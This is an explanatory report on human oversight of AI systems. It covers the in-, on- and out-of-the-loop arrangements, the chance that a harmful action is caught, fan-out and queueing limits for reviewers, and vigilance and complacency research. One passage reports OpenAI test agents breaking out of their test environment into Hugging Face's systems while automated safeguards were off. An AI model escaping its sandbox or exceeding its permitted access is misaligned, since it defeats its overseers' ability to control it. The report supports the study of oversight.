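# Human oversight of AI systems when overseers are outnumbered, passive or absent

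## What an overseer does and how oversight fails

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person supervises the system and can influence what it does or reverse its effects. The overseer may be a doctor checking a diagnosis proposed by software, a safety driver in a self-driving car, or a programmer watching an AI agent (a system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands or sending messages). Regulators rely heavily on human oversight to reduce risk, and the EU's AI Act requires it for every system it classes as high-risk.

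*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the overseer's work as a cycle. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk in what it is doing, decides whether to intervene, acts on that decision, and goes back to monitoring. Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case to someone else. Some oversight takes days or weeks, as when a developer studies a model's accumulated results and retrains it. Real-time oversight is harder because the person has to catch a single output before it does damage.

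Testing a system beforehand does not remove the need for human oversight, least of all with agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail. They also warn that oversight is not reliable just because an overseer is present.

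### In, on and out of the loop

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the system cannot act until a person approves, as when an email assistant drafts a reply and waits for its owner to press "send". In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a car steers and brakes on the motorway while the driver watches the road and can take the wheel. In a human-out-of-the-loop arrangement, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. A spam filter that deletes a job offer while its owner is asleep is out of the loop, even if the owner later finds out and changes the settings.

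The terms used to describe human oversight come from several fields. Engineers call it "supervisory control" when a person sets a machine's goals, watches it carry them out and steps in when needed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank developed the idea in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Autopilots moved pilots from flying the aircraft towards watching it fly. Mitchell and colleagues trace one current duty of a "human in the loop", preventing unintended harm, to aviation, and another, authorising consequential actions, to the debate over autonomous weapons. Machine learning added another meaning, in which people label data or give feedback that developers use to train the model.

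The clearest definitions came from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by whether they use force only on a human command, under an operator who can override them (on-the-loop), or without any human input. The terms in the US directive on autonomous weapons don't match these categories exactly. The directive calls an on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", but Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that its broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

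Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of it. In civilian systems too, the name of an arrangement describes what the designers intended, and the person may have much less influence in practice. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, imagines two hospitals that use software called DocBot to write treatment plans. One applies the plans automatically, and the other has doctors review them. Most patients would prefer the second hospital. But if its doctors have no authority to change a plan, or cannot tell a good plan from a bad one, their review makes patients trust the treatment more without improving it.

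### From a harmful action to a stopped one

Before a person can stop a harmful action, the action has to reach that person, the person has to notice that something is wrong, and the person has to act in time, with the power to change the outcome. The chance that all of this happens is a product:

P(harm stopped) = P(reached) × P(noticed, given reached) × P(stopped in time, given noticed)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of harmful actions reach a reviewer, that the reviewer recognises half of those, and that 80% of the recognised ones can still be stopped. The chance of stopping a harmful action is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Out of 100 harmful actions, ten never reach the reviewer, who fails to recognise another 45 and recognises nine too late or cannot stop them. The reviewer stops the other 36, so 64 go through despite nominal human oversight.

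Because the terms multiply, the result can't exceed the smallest of them. Sending every harmful action to the reviewer would raise the total only from 36 to 40, and a stop button that always worked would instead raise it to 45. If the reviewer noticed every harmful action they were sent, the total would rise from 36 to 72.

The terms also affect one another, so reviewing more can reduce safety. If the operator routes everything to the same reviewer, and the extra haste cuts the chance of noticing a problem from 0.5 to 0.3, the product falls to 1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

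An outnumbered overseer faces more activity than one person can examine, so most of it goes through unseen, however attentive the person is. A passive overseer has the evidence in front of them but doesn't notice it. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' data protection authority, recounts the case. US investigators found that the distraction had impaired the driver's ability to respond, and they also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to detect or prevent such distraction.

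An absent overseer cannot stop the system in time. For example, an agent that pays invoices overnight might flag a doubtful one but still pay it at 2 a.m. When the accountant opens the flag at 9 a.m., they see at once that the invoice is a fraud, but the money has already been sent. A person at their desk can also be effectively absent if they have no power over the result. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

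Real cases usually fit more than one of these descriptions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal authority to override it. But according to the EDPS, they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and the way the results were presented made them hard to judge. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Hiring more advisers would have reduced caseloads, but it would not have removed the prohibition.

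In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) puts the number of agents that had been collaborating at around 1,200. OpenAI had disabled its usual safeguards for the test, and the models ran without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity, according to *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone). Oversight therefore depended heavily on people. In late May, an internal team had seen agents getting onto the internet. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that on-call staff investigated and decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

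So at least one warning reached people who could act, and they saw that the activity was suspicious but misjudged how much it mattered. OpenAI says that early signals could have triggered an earlier response, though it adds that this is a judgment made in hindsight. Gaube and colleagues separate detecting a cue from interpreting it correctly, and this case is a reason to require both before counting a problem as "noticed" in the formula. They also split the stopping stage into whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act and whether a workable intervention exists at that moment.

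### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used account of what an overseer needs to be effective. On this account, a person is an effective overseer if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The means required depend on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while an overseer of software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues call an option that does not work, such as a broken stop button, a "pseudo-option".

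An overseer has epistemic access when they know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Their knowledge need not be perfect, only good enough for the job.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Lack of sleep or intoxication can take it away, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person can't keep their mind from wandering. On this view, the job often causes the inattention, so replacing the overseer will not help much.

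Fitting intentions are present when the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to the other interests at stake. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows how an employer can undermine them. The scheme matched tax records against the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that they understood the system well enough to override it and in theory had the power to do so, but that performance targets rewarded the volume of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. It seems odd to blame the employees' intentions alone, since management had set the targets. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study built on co-design workshops, adopts the same conditions and argues that designers cannot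 keep out people with bad motives, but that designing work to be motivating and satisfying may make good motives more likely.

The conditions do not match the steps of the chain one-to-one. Time pressure can undermine several conditions at once. An overseer with only a few seconds to react to a warning may not have time to understand it, and an override available for a split second gives no causal power to someone who cannot press the button that fast. An outnumbered overseer may know the system well but still lack epistemic access to a harmful action because it never appeared on their screen.

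Details also get lost when others repeat the list. The EDPS repeats the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning the ability to override the system when appropriate. That is close to causal power, and the list no longer requires that the person be able to keep paying attention, though the EDPS discusses distraction elsewhere. A compliance officer using the EDPS list could conclude that the Uber driver met every condition except, perhaps, intentions.

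Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree. They do not say how much is enough in a given setting, and answering that requires quantitative data.

### Forty agents and one reviewer

If a company runs 40 AI agents and each takes 25 actions an hour, such as editing a file, sending a message or changing a customer's record, the agents together take 1,000 actions an hour. If a careful review of one action takes three minutes, reviewing them all would take 3,000 minutes of work every hour. That would require 50 reviewers, more than the number of agents, even if the reviewers took no breaks and the actions arrived at a steady rate.

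One person, working without pause, can review 20 actions an hour, or 2% of the total. If that person picks actions at random, P(reached) is 0.02. With the earlier values for noticing and stopping, the product is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.008, so the reviewer stops fewer than one harmful action in a hundred.

Forty agents is few by the standards of late 2026. In a demonstration that Anthropic published in November, its model Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. A single engineer set the task, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo*. If 1,000 agents each took 25 actions an hour, reviewing every action would take 1,250 people.

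Even if the company with 40 agents hired its 50 reviewers, they would make two kinds of mistakes. A miss is a harmful action or wrong output that the reviewer lets through. A false alarm is a harmless action or correct output that the reviewer stops or flags. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight in these terms, which come from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Making a reviewer stricter reduces misses but increases false alarms, and making them more lenient does the opposite. To reduce both, the reviewer needs better evidence or more skill at judging it.

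The number of harmless actions reviewers stop for each harmful one depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. Suppose two of the company's 1,000 hourly actions are harmful, and the reviewers stop 90% of harmful actions (their catch rate) and wrongly stop 5% of harmless ones. On average they stop 1.8 harmful actions and about 50 harmless ones an hour, so only about one stop in 29 is justified. If 200 of the 1,000 actions were harmful, reviewers with the same rates would stop 180 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones, and more than four in five stops would be justified.

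A low base rate also makes overall accuracy a poor measure of an overseer. If two in 1,000 actions were harmful, a reviewer who approved everything without looking would be right 99.8% of the time. The reviewers who catch nine in ten harmful actions would be right about 95% of the time.

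## How many systems one person can oversee

Reviewing every action of the 40 agents would take 50 people. Under lighter supervision, an agent can run alone for a while, stop with a question, take a few minutes of someone's time and carry on. The number of agents one person can oversee then depends on how long each one runs alone and how much attention it needs when it stops.

In the early 2000s, robotics researchers studied how many robots one person could supervise and keep working at the same time. They called this number "fan-out".

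### Calculating fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich start from what happens when a user ignores a robot. Their example is a simple robot that drives in the direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it going again.

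One robot therefore takes up this share of its user's time:

attention demand = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

Fan-out is the inverse:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose an AI agent runs for 20 minutes between questions and each question needs 4 minutes of attention. A full cycle lasts 24 minutes and uses 4 minutes of the person's time, so the fan-out is 24 / 4 = 6. The person spends 4 minutes on each of six agents in turn and gets back to the first just as it stops with its next question. A car, by contrast, needs its driver's attention almost constantly, so its neglect time is close to zero and its fan-out is close to 1.

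The fan-out rises when the agent runs longer or each interaction is shorter. It would rise to 11 if the agent ran for 40 minutes instead of 20, or if each interaction took 2 minutes instead of 4. But a designer can't always improve run time or interaction time without harming the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run much longer by itself, but its user could spend so long writing the instructions that the fan-out would fall.

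A high fan-out isn't necessarily safe. Slowing a robot down raises its neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but doesn't otherwise improve the robot. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that a robot can approach its target at full speed while heading into a dead end. Similarly, an AI agent that never asks anything has a very long neglect time if the test is whether it is still working, but a much shorter one if the test is whether it is still doing what its user wanted. The second test is the relevant one for oversight, and it is harder to measure.

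Some early evidence supported the idea that giving a robot more autonomy frees its operator's attention. Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot remotely. With the more autonomous of two control schemes, they did far more arithmetic and drove marginally better, although very few people took part. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) then developed neglect tolerance as a way to work out how much of this free time a person could spend on other robots.

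### Why the real number is lower

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user. They put a robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The results were consistently too high because, as videotapes showed, users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end. Many also gave it only short-range goals because they didn't trust it to get around small obstacles.

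So a user's trust affects fan-out as much as the machine's ability does. If the person with the 20-minute agents checks each one after 10 minutes, the fan-out drops from 6 to (10 + 4) / 4 = 3.5. Checking early may still be worthwhile, because it might catch an agent going wrong.

Interaction time also grows with the number of systems. Olsen and Wood break it into choosing which robot needs attention next, recalling what that robot was doing and why, working out a solution, and giving the command. Choosing and recalling take almost no time with one robot but longer with several, especially when the robots are in very different situations. If rebuilding the context adds two minutes to each four-minute interaction with an AI agent, the fan-out falls from 6 to (20 + 6) / 6, or about 4.3.

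Agents also lose time waiting for the person. One person can handle six agents without delay only if each runs for exactly 20 minutes. In practice, two will sometimes stop together, and at other times all six will be running and the person will have nothing to do. Suppose the running times and the time the person spends on each stopped agent vary randomly around their averages, following the exponential distribution (many short times, a few very long ones). A standard queueing calculation gives an average of four agents running instead of five. The person is busy only 81% of the time, but a stopped agent waits an average of nearly six minutes for attention.

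Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, quantified the loss for operators supervising several drones, and separated a drone's waiting time by cause. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) summarises the categories. A drone waits while the operator understands and solves its problem, while the operator deals with other drones, and while the operator has not yet responded to the new situation.

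Cummings and Mitchell attribute that last delay to situation awareness. They studied a highly automated system where operators stepped in only for exceptions, which should produce few queues and short interactions. The delay still cut the number of drones an operator could handle by 36%, compared with a model that left out waiting. The same cut would reduce a fan-out of 6 to 3.8. An AI agent that has stopped unnoticed in a background window loses time in the same way, though the reduction need not be exactly 36%.

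### Requests in a queue

If each agent needs a sixth of a person's time, six agents take up all of it, so a fan-out of 6 leaves no slack. Queueing theory describes what happens as an overseer approaches that limit. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* applies it to one operator in charge of air, surface and underwater vehicles.

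The reviewer in the earlier example handles 20 requests an hour, at an average of three minutes each. Utilisation is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming requests take up, which is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. In the simplest model, the average time a request waits before the reviewer starts on it is:

mean wait = utilisation / (service rate − arrival rate)

At 16 requests an hour, utilisation is 16 / 20 = 0.8 and the mean wait is 0.8 / (20 − 16) = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes.

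| Requests an hour | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | grows without limit |

The wait climbs so steeply because a busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up. When 19 requests arrive each hour, the reviewer can fit in only one extra review an hour, so a chance cluster of five requests can take hours to clear.

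If the 40 agents escalate 2% of their 1,000 hourly actions to a person for a decision, the reviewer gets 20 requests an hour and is at capacity. The mean wait is 12 minutes at 1.6% and 57 minutes at 1.9%, a difference of only three escalations per thousand actions. To keep the wait down to three minutes, the agents could escalate only 1% of their actions, and the reviewer would be asked about a harmful action only if it was in that 1%. With a second reviewer working from the same queue, 20 requests an hour would wait only one minute on average.

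The effect of a long wait depends on whether the agent needs approval before it acts. If it does, a 57-minute wait delays the work by 57 minutes. If it flags the action and goes ahead, as the agent that paid a fraudulent invoice overnight did, the reviewer may see the flag too late.

The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times follow the exponential distribution. It also assumes that one reviewer takes requests in order of arrival and never tires or speeds up, and that no request drops out of the queue. If every review took exactly three minutes, the waits would halve, to 6 minutes at 16 requests an hour and 28.5 minutes at 19, but they would still grow without limit as the rate approached 20.

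The model also assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however long the queue is, which is wrong for agents that stop until they get an answer. Forty such agents can never have more than 40 requests outstanding. If they escalate 2% of their actions, the mean wait settles at about 13 minutes, with four to five agents stopped at any moment. The queue can grow without limit only if agents keep working after they ask. A strict approval rule therefore slows agents to roughly the reviewer's pace, while a system of flags doesn't.

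*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines failures that include oversight saturating faster than people can intervene. An outside observer may not see a growing queue when this happens, because reviewers can speed up. A reviewer who spends 90 seconds on each request instead of three minutes can handle 40 an hour instead of 20. The queue disappears, but whether the reviews are still useful depends on what the reviewer skipped.

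### AI agents at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of its own workforce. The study draws on internal data and 17 interviews with employees. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, two of its four authors are economists at the company, one is a professor at MIT and one is a data scientist at Atlassian.

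By August 2026, AI agents were working about six hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. In the research teams, the ratio was 19 to one. If those employees did nothing but supervise, they could give each hour of agent work an average of ten minutes of attention, or just over three minutes in research.

These ratios compare hours, so they should not be read as fan-outs. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the study assumes a 40-hour week for each person and adds up the running time of agents and the subagents they start, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. An agent that splits a job among ten subagents for an hour adds at least ten hours to the total, though its user may have dealt with only one agent. The study also counts all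 agent hours equally, whatever they produce.

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the study describes human attention as the bottleneck. In interactive sessions, waiting for a person accounted for about 80% of the elapsed time. In the example with six agents and random timing, the agents are stopped for about a third of the time, and one person would need around 25 agents for that share to reach 80%. But an agent also waits when its user is in a meeting or has lost interest in the task, and the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

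The most striking estimate is of how long people would need just to read what their agents write in a week.

| Department | Hours of reading a week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Sales | 35 | 88% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading everything an engineer's agents write in a week would take an estimated 424 hours. A week has only 168, so an engineer who read day and night would get through less than half. Hochstein explains that the estimate assumes 0.75 words per token (the unit of text in which models write) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, 424 hours of reading is more than six million words. Much of that may not need to be read, such as notes on intermediate steps, but 250 words a minute is fast for anyone checking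 code or a contract for errors. The estimate is good evidence that engineers can't review everything their agents write, but it is little help in deciding how much they should review.

Employees can't easily tell which requests to answer first, either. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with the same urgency whatever the problem, like children who want a juice box opened as badly as they want a cut finger treated. This matters most when a reviewer has a long queue, because a serious request can wait behind many trivial ones.

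The study calls managing agents "meta-work", which includes writing instructions for groups of agents, tracking what they do and reviewing their results. Meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and Hochstein reports 29% for infrastructure, the highest of any group. These are shares of sessions, so they don't measure how many hours people spent on supervision. Some employees have tried to automate this work by having one agent sort other agents' requests or review their output.

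Anthropic found that the average number of human interventions per internal session with Claude Code, its programming agent, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on its users' hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so at least part of the fall probably happened because the agent needed less help. But people with more sessions open also have less time to intervene in each, and a count of interventions can't distinguish between these two explanations.

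Anthropic is an unusual place to study this because it builds and sells the agents, and it was preparing to offer shares to the public when the study came out. The authors say that a laboratory adopting its own models doesn't represent most companies. The study is also limited as evidence about oversight, because its figures on waiting, reading and meta-work measure how much there was to supervise and how people spent their time, but not how many of the agents' mistakes they missed.

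People can still approve thousands of changes when each one is quick to check. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week project in August in which Claude found and fixed causes of slowness in Anthropic's own app. At one point more than 150 threads were running at once, and engineers approved every one of more than 3,000 changes. At three minutes each, the approvals would take 150 hours, or about two people working full-time for the two weeks. At 15 minutes each, they would take more than nine people.

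The engineers had protection besides their own reading. Automatic checks rejected changes that undid an earlier gain, temporary switches controlled the risky changes, and employees got the riskiest ones before customers did. The team reported no rollbacks or customer-facing incidents. It is impossible to say how much of that success came from the human approvals, since speed is unusually easy to test by machine.

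### A company that doubled its output

Better evidence on the reviewers comes from a company that does not make AI models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before they merge it into the product.

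The firm reached that point in ten months. By April 2026 its developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to review. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably rose by even more.

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Across the firm, the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

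The amount of careful review rose slightly, even though its share fell. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were 310 at the end. By those percentages, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly as expected with 1.5 times as many reviewers working as before. The number without a comment rose from 61 to about 245, and the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Each reviewer could do a more or less fixed amount of careful review, so most of the extra code received none.

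The delays are consistent with a queue near capacity. He and colleagues measured the 90th percentile of the time from first commit to completion. For pull requests that received human comments, it was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more of them received no substantive human review. A manager who watched only the overall figure would have missed the continuing delays in human review.

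It is less clear that the code got worse. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Some reviewers who approved changes without comment may also have read them carefully and found nothing wrong.

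The firm was a favourable case for AI, with no limit on spending and many new code repositories, and developers chose when to start using the tools. The exact size of the productivity gain is therefore uncertain. The change in reviewing is easier to establish because it comes from a direct count of who reviewed what, but the data cover only one company.

### When requests arrive together

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, the company had 3,000 robotaxis and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, or one agent for roughly 43 vehicles. The number of vehicles per agent answering routine questions could be higher, because the 70 include a US-based team that handles emergencies, or lower, because not every vehicle is on the road at once.

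These agents answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. A car's software sends a request when it needs information, and it can accept or reject the agent's advice. The arrangement therefore depends on the software detecting when it needs help. If the software misreads a situation and assigns high confidence to that reading, it sends no request and the problem never reaches a person. More staff can shorten the wait for an answer, but they can't help when no request is sent.

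The ratio also doesn't show how the requests are spread over time. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. Waymo said its cars had got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage had caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion.

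A well-staffed service can still end up with a backlog, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once every two hours, and each answer takes a minute. The service's 70 agents then get 25 requests a minute and are busy only 36% of the time, so hardly any car has to wait. Now suppose a power cut makes 700 cars ask at the same moment. The agents can answer 70 requests a minute, so the last cars wait nine minutes for someone to start on theirs. The ratio of cars to agents hasn't changed, and the agents may still be idle for most of the day.

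A large team can absorb ordinary random variation, because a busy moment for one car is usually a quiet one for another, but this doesn't help when one event causes all the requests. AI agents that share a model, a password or a supplier have the same problem. If an expired password stops all 40 agents in the earlier example at once, and the single reviewer spends three minutes on each, the last one waits almost two hours. Until then, the agents may have been asking for help only a few times a day. What an agent does while it waits matters most at these moments, because stopping can avoid one risk but create another, as when a car stops in the middle of a junction.

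To judge whether 70 people are enough, an outsider would need to know how often the cars request help, how long each answer takes and how closely the requests cluster in time. In February 2026, US senator Ed Markey sent Waymo and six other companies 14 questions about their remote operations, including, according to his office's report, how often humans intervene. All seven replied, but Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none disclosed how often their staff step in.

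## What passive monitoring does to people

A company can avoid a backlog by giving each overseer fewer systems, or by using systems that rarely need help. The overseer then spends most of the shift watching and waiting. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s and found that people are bad at it, even when they try hard.

### Attention fades with time

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He reduced the job to a simple test in which a pointer moved round a blank clock face in small, regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour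 after that, according to the results published in 1948.

Researchers call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of experiments on it and describes a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. In the vast majority of conditions, people became worse at telling targets from non-targets between the first and last parts of the session. The average effect size was 0.71, which is fairly large by the usual conventions.

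Researchers still disagree about why people on watch come to report fewer targets. Under signal detection theory, they may have become less able to recognise targets, or they may want more evidence before reporting one. Two teams applied the theory in 1963 and came to opposite conclusions. By the late 1970s most of the evidence pointed to a growing reluctance to report, but the 1995 meta-analysis found that the ability to recognise targets declined in many kinds of task.

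Klein and Feltmate note that false alarms are so rare in many of these experiments that sensitivity is hard to measure reliably. They also raise a third possibility, that people stop looking. Someone who is daydreaming reports nothing, which looks much like reluctance combined with a loss of sensitivity in the statistics.

A manager could ask an overseer who is reluctant to raise an alarm to report weaker suspicions, but that would not help one whose mind had wandered. Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

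An AI agent's activity log is more varied than a clock face, so attention may fade at a different rate than it did in Mackworth's test. But the basic problem is the same, since almost everything in the log is harmless.

### Rare problems are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this with a simulation of airport baggage screening. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. When half of the pictures contained a tool, they missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

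A leading explanation of this "low-prevalence effect" is that people give up the search sooner and want more evidence before they call something a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "nothing there", by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

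Professionals are not immune. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professional searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners.

The shift makes sense for someone trying to make as few mistakes as possible. If 99 pictures in 100 are harmless, a faint suspicion is usually wrong. But the shift is a bad response when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a bomb or a tumour.

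In most of the experiments, targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time, but real threats can be much rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the earlier example of 40 AI agents, 0.2% of actions were harmful. A reviewer who did well in a test where half of the actions were harmful could do much worse at that rate.

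### Trusting a system that usually works

Mackworth's volunteers had no automated help. Overseers of an automated system usually have a machine that handles most problems correctly, so they may check it too little, which is called automation complacency. Automation bias is the separate problem of following a system's output despite conflicting evidence.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the best-known experiment and reported it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered to keep a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which the volunteers had to catch themselves.

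For some volunteers, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with constant reliability caught roughly a third of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while those with variable reliability caught roughly four-fifths.

A likely reason is that automation with constant reliability gives people no cause to change how often they check the gauges. When reliability varies, each period of low reliability reminds them that the gauges still need watching.

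The competing tasks mattered just as much. In a second experiment the volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every malfunction whether or not the reliability varied. So boredom can't be the whole explanation, since the people with the least to do did best. A volunteer who steers badly sees the mistake immediately, but one who neglects the gauges notices nothing until a malfunction gets through. People with several jobs give their attention to the one that needs it most often. An engineer who writes code while an agent works in another window is in much the same position.

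Checking a reliable system less often can be perfectly rational. A check is worth making if:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose an agent that pays invoices makes one bad payment in 1,000, and that a check catches 80% of bad payments and costs $3 of an accountant's time. If a bad payment costs $500, each check saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × $500 = $0.40, so the accountant is right to skip it. If a bad payment costs $50,000, each check saves an average of $40, and skipping it is a mistake. The check breaks even when a bad payment costs $3,750.

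The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who checks as often as they should will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something breaks. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less. In the 1993 experiment, people caught fewer failures under constant automation, but the experiment did not establish how much checking would have been right, given their other tasks.

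Checking less becomes an error when the person misjudges how often the agent makes mistakes. An agent's record on routine invoices is weak evidence of how it will handle a new supplier, or how it will behave after its developer replaces the underlying model. People can also underestimate mistakes by counting only the ones they found. If an accountant checks 100 of 1,000 payments and finds three bad ones, the better estimate is about 30 bad payments in total, most of which nobody has seen, rather than three.

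The calculation also goes wrong when someone else bears the losses. A reviewer who skips a check to save three minutes may be acting in their own interest while putting a customer at risk.

### Losing the ability to take over

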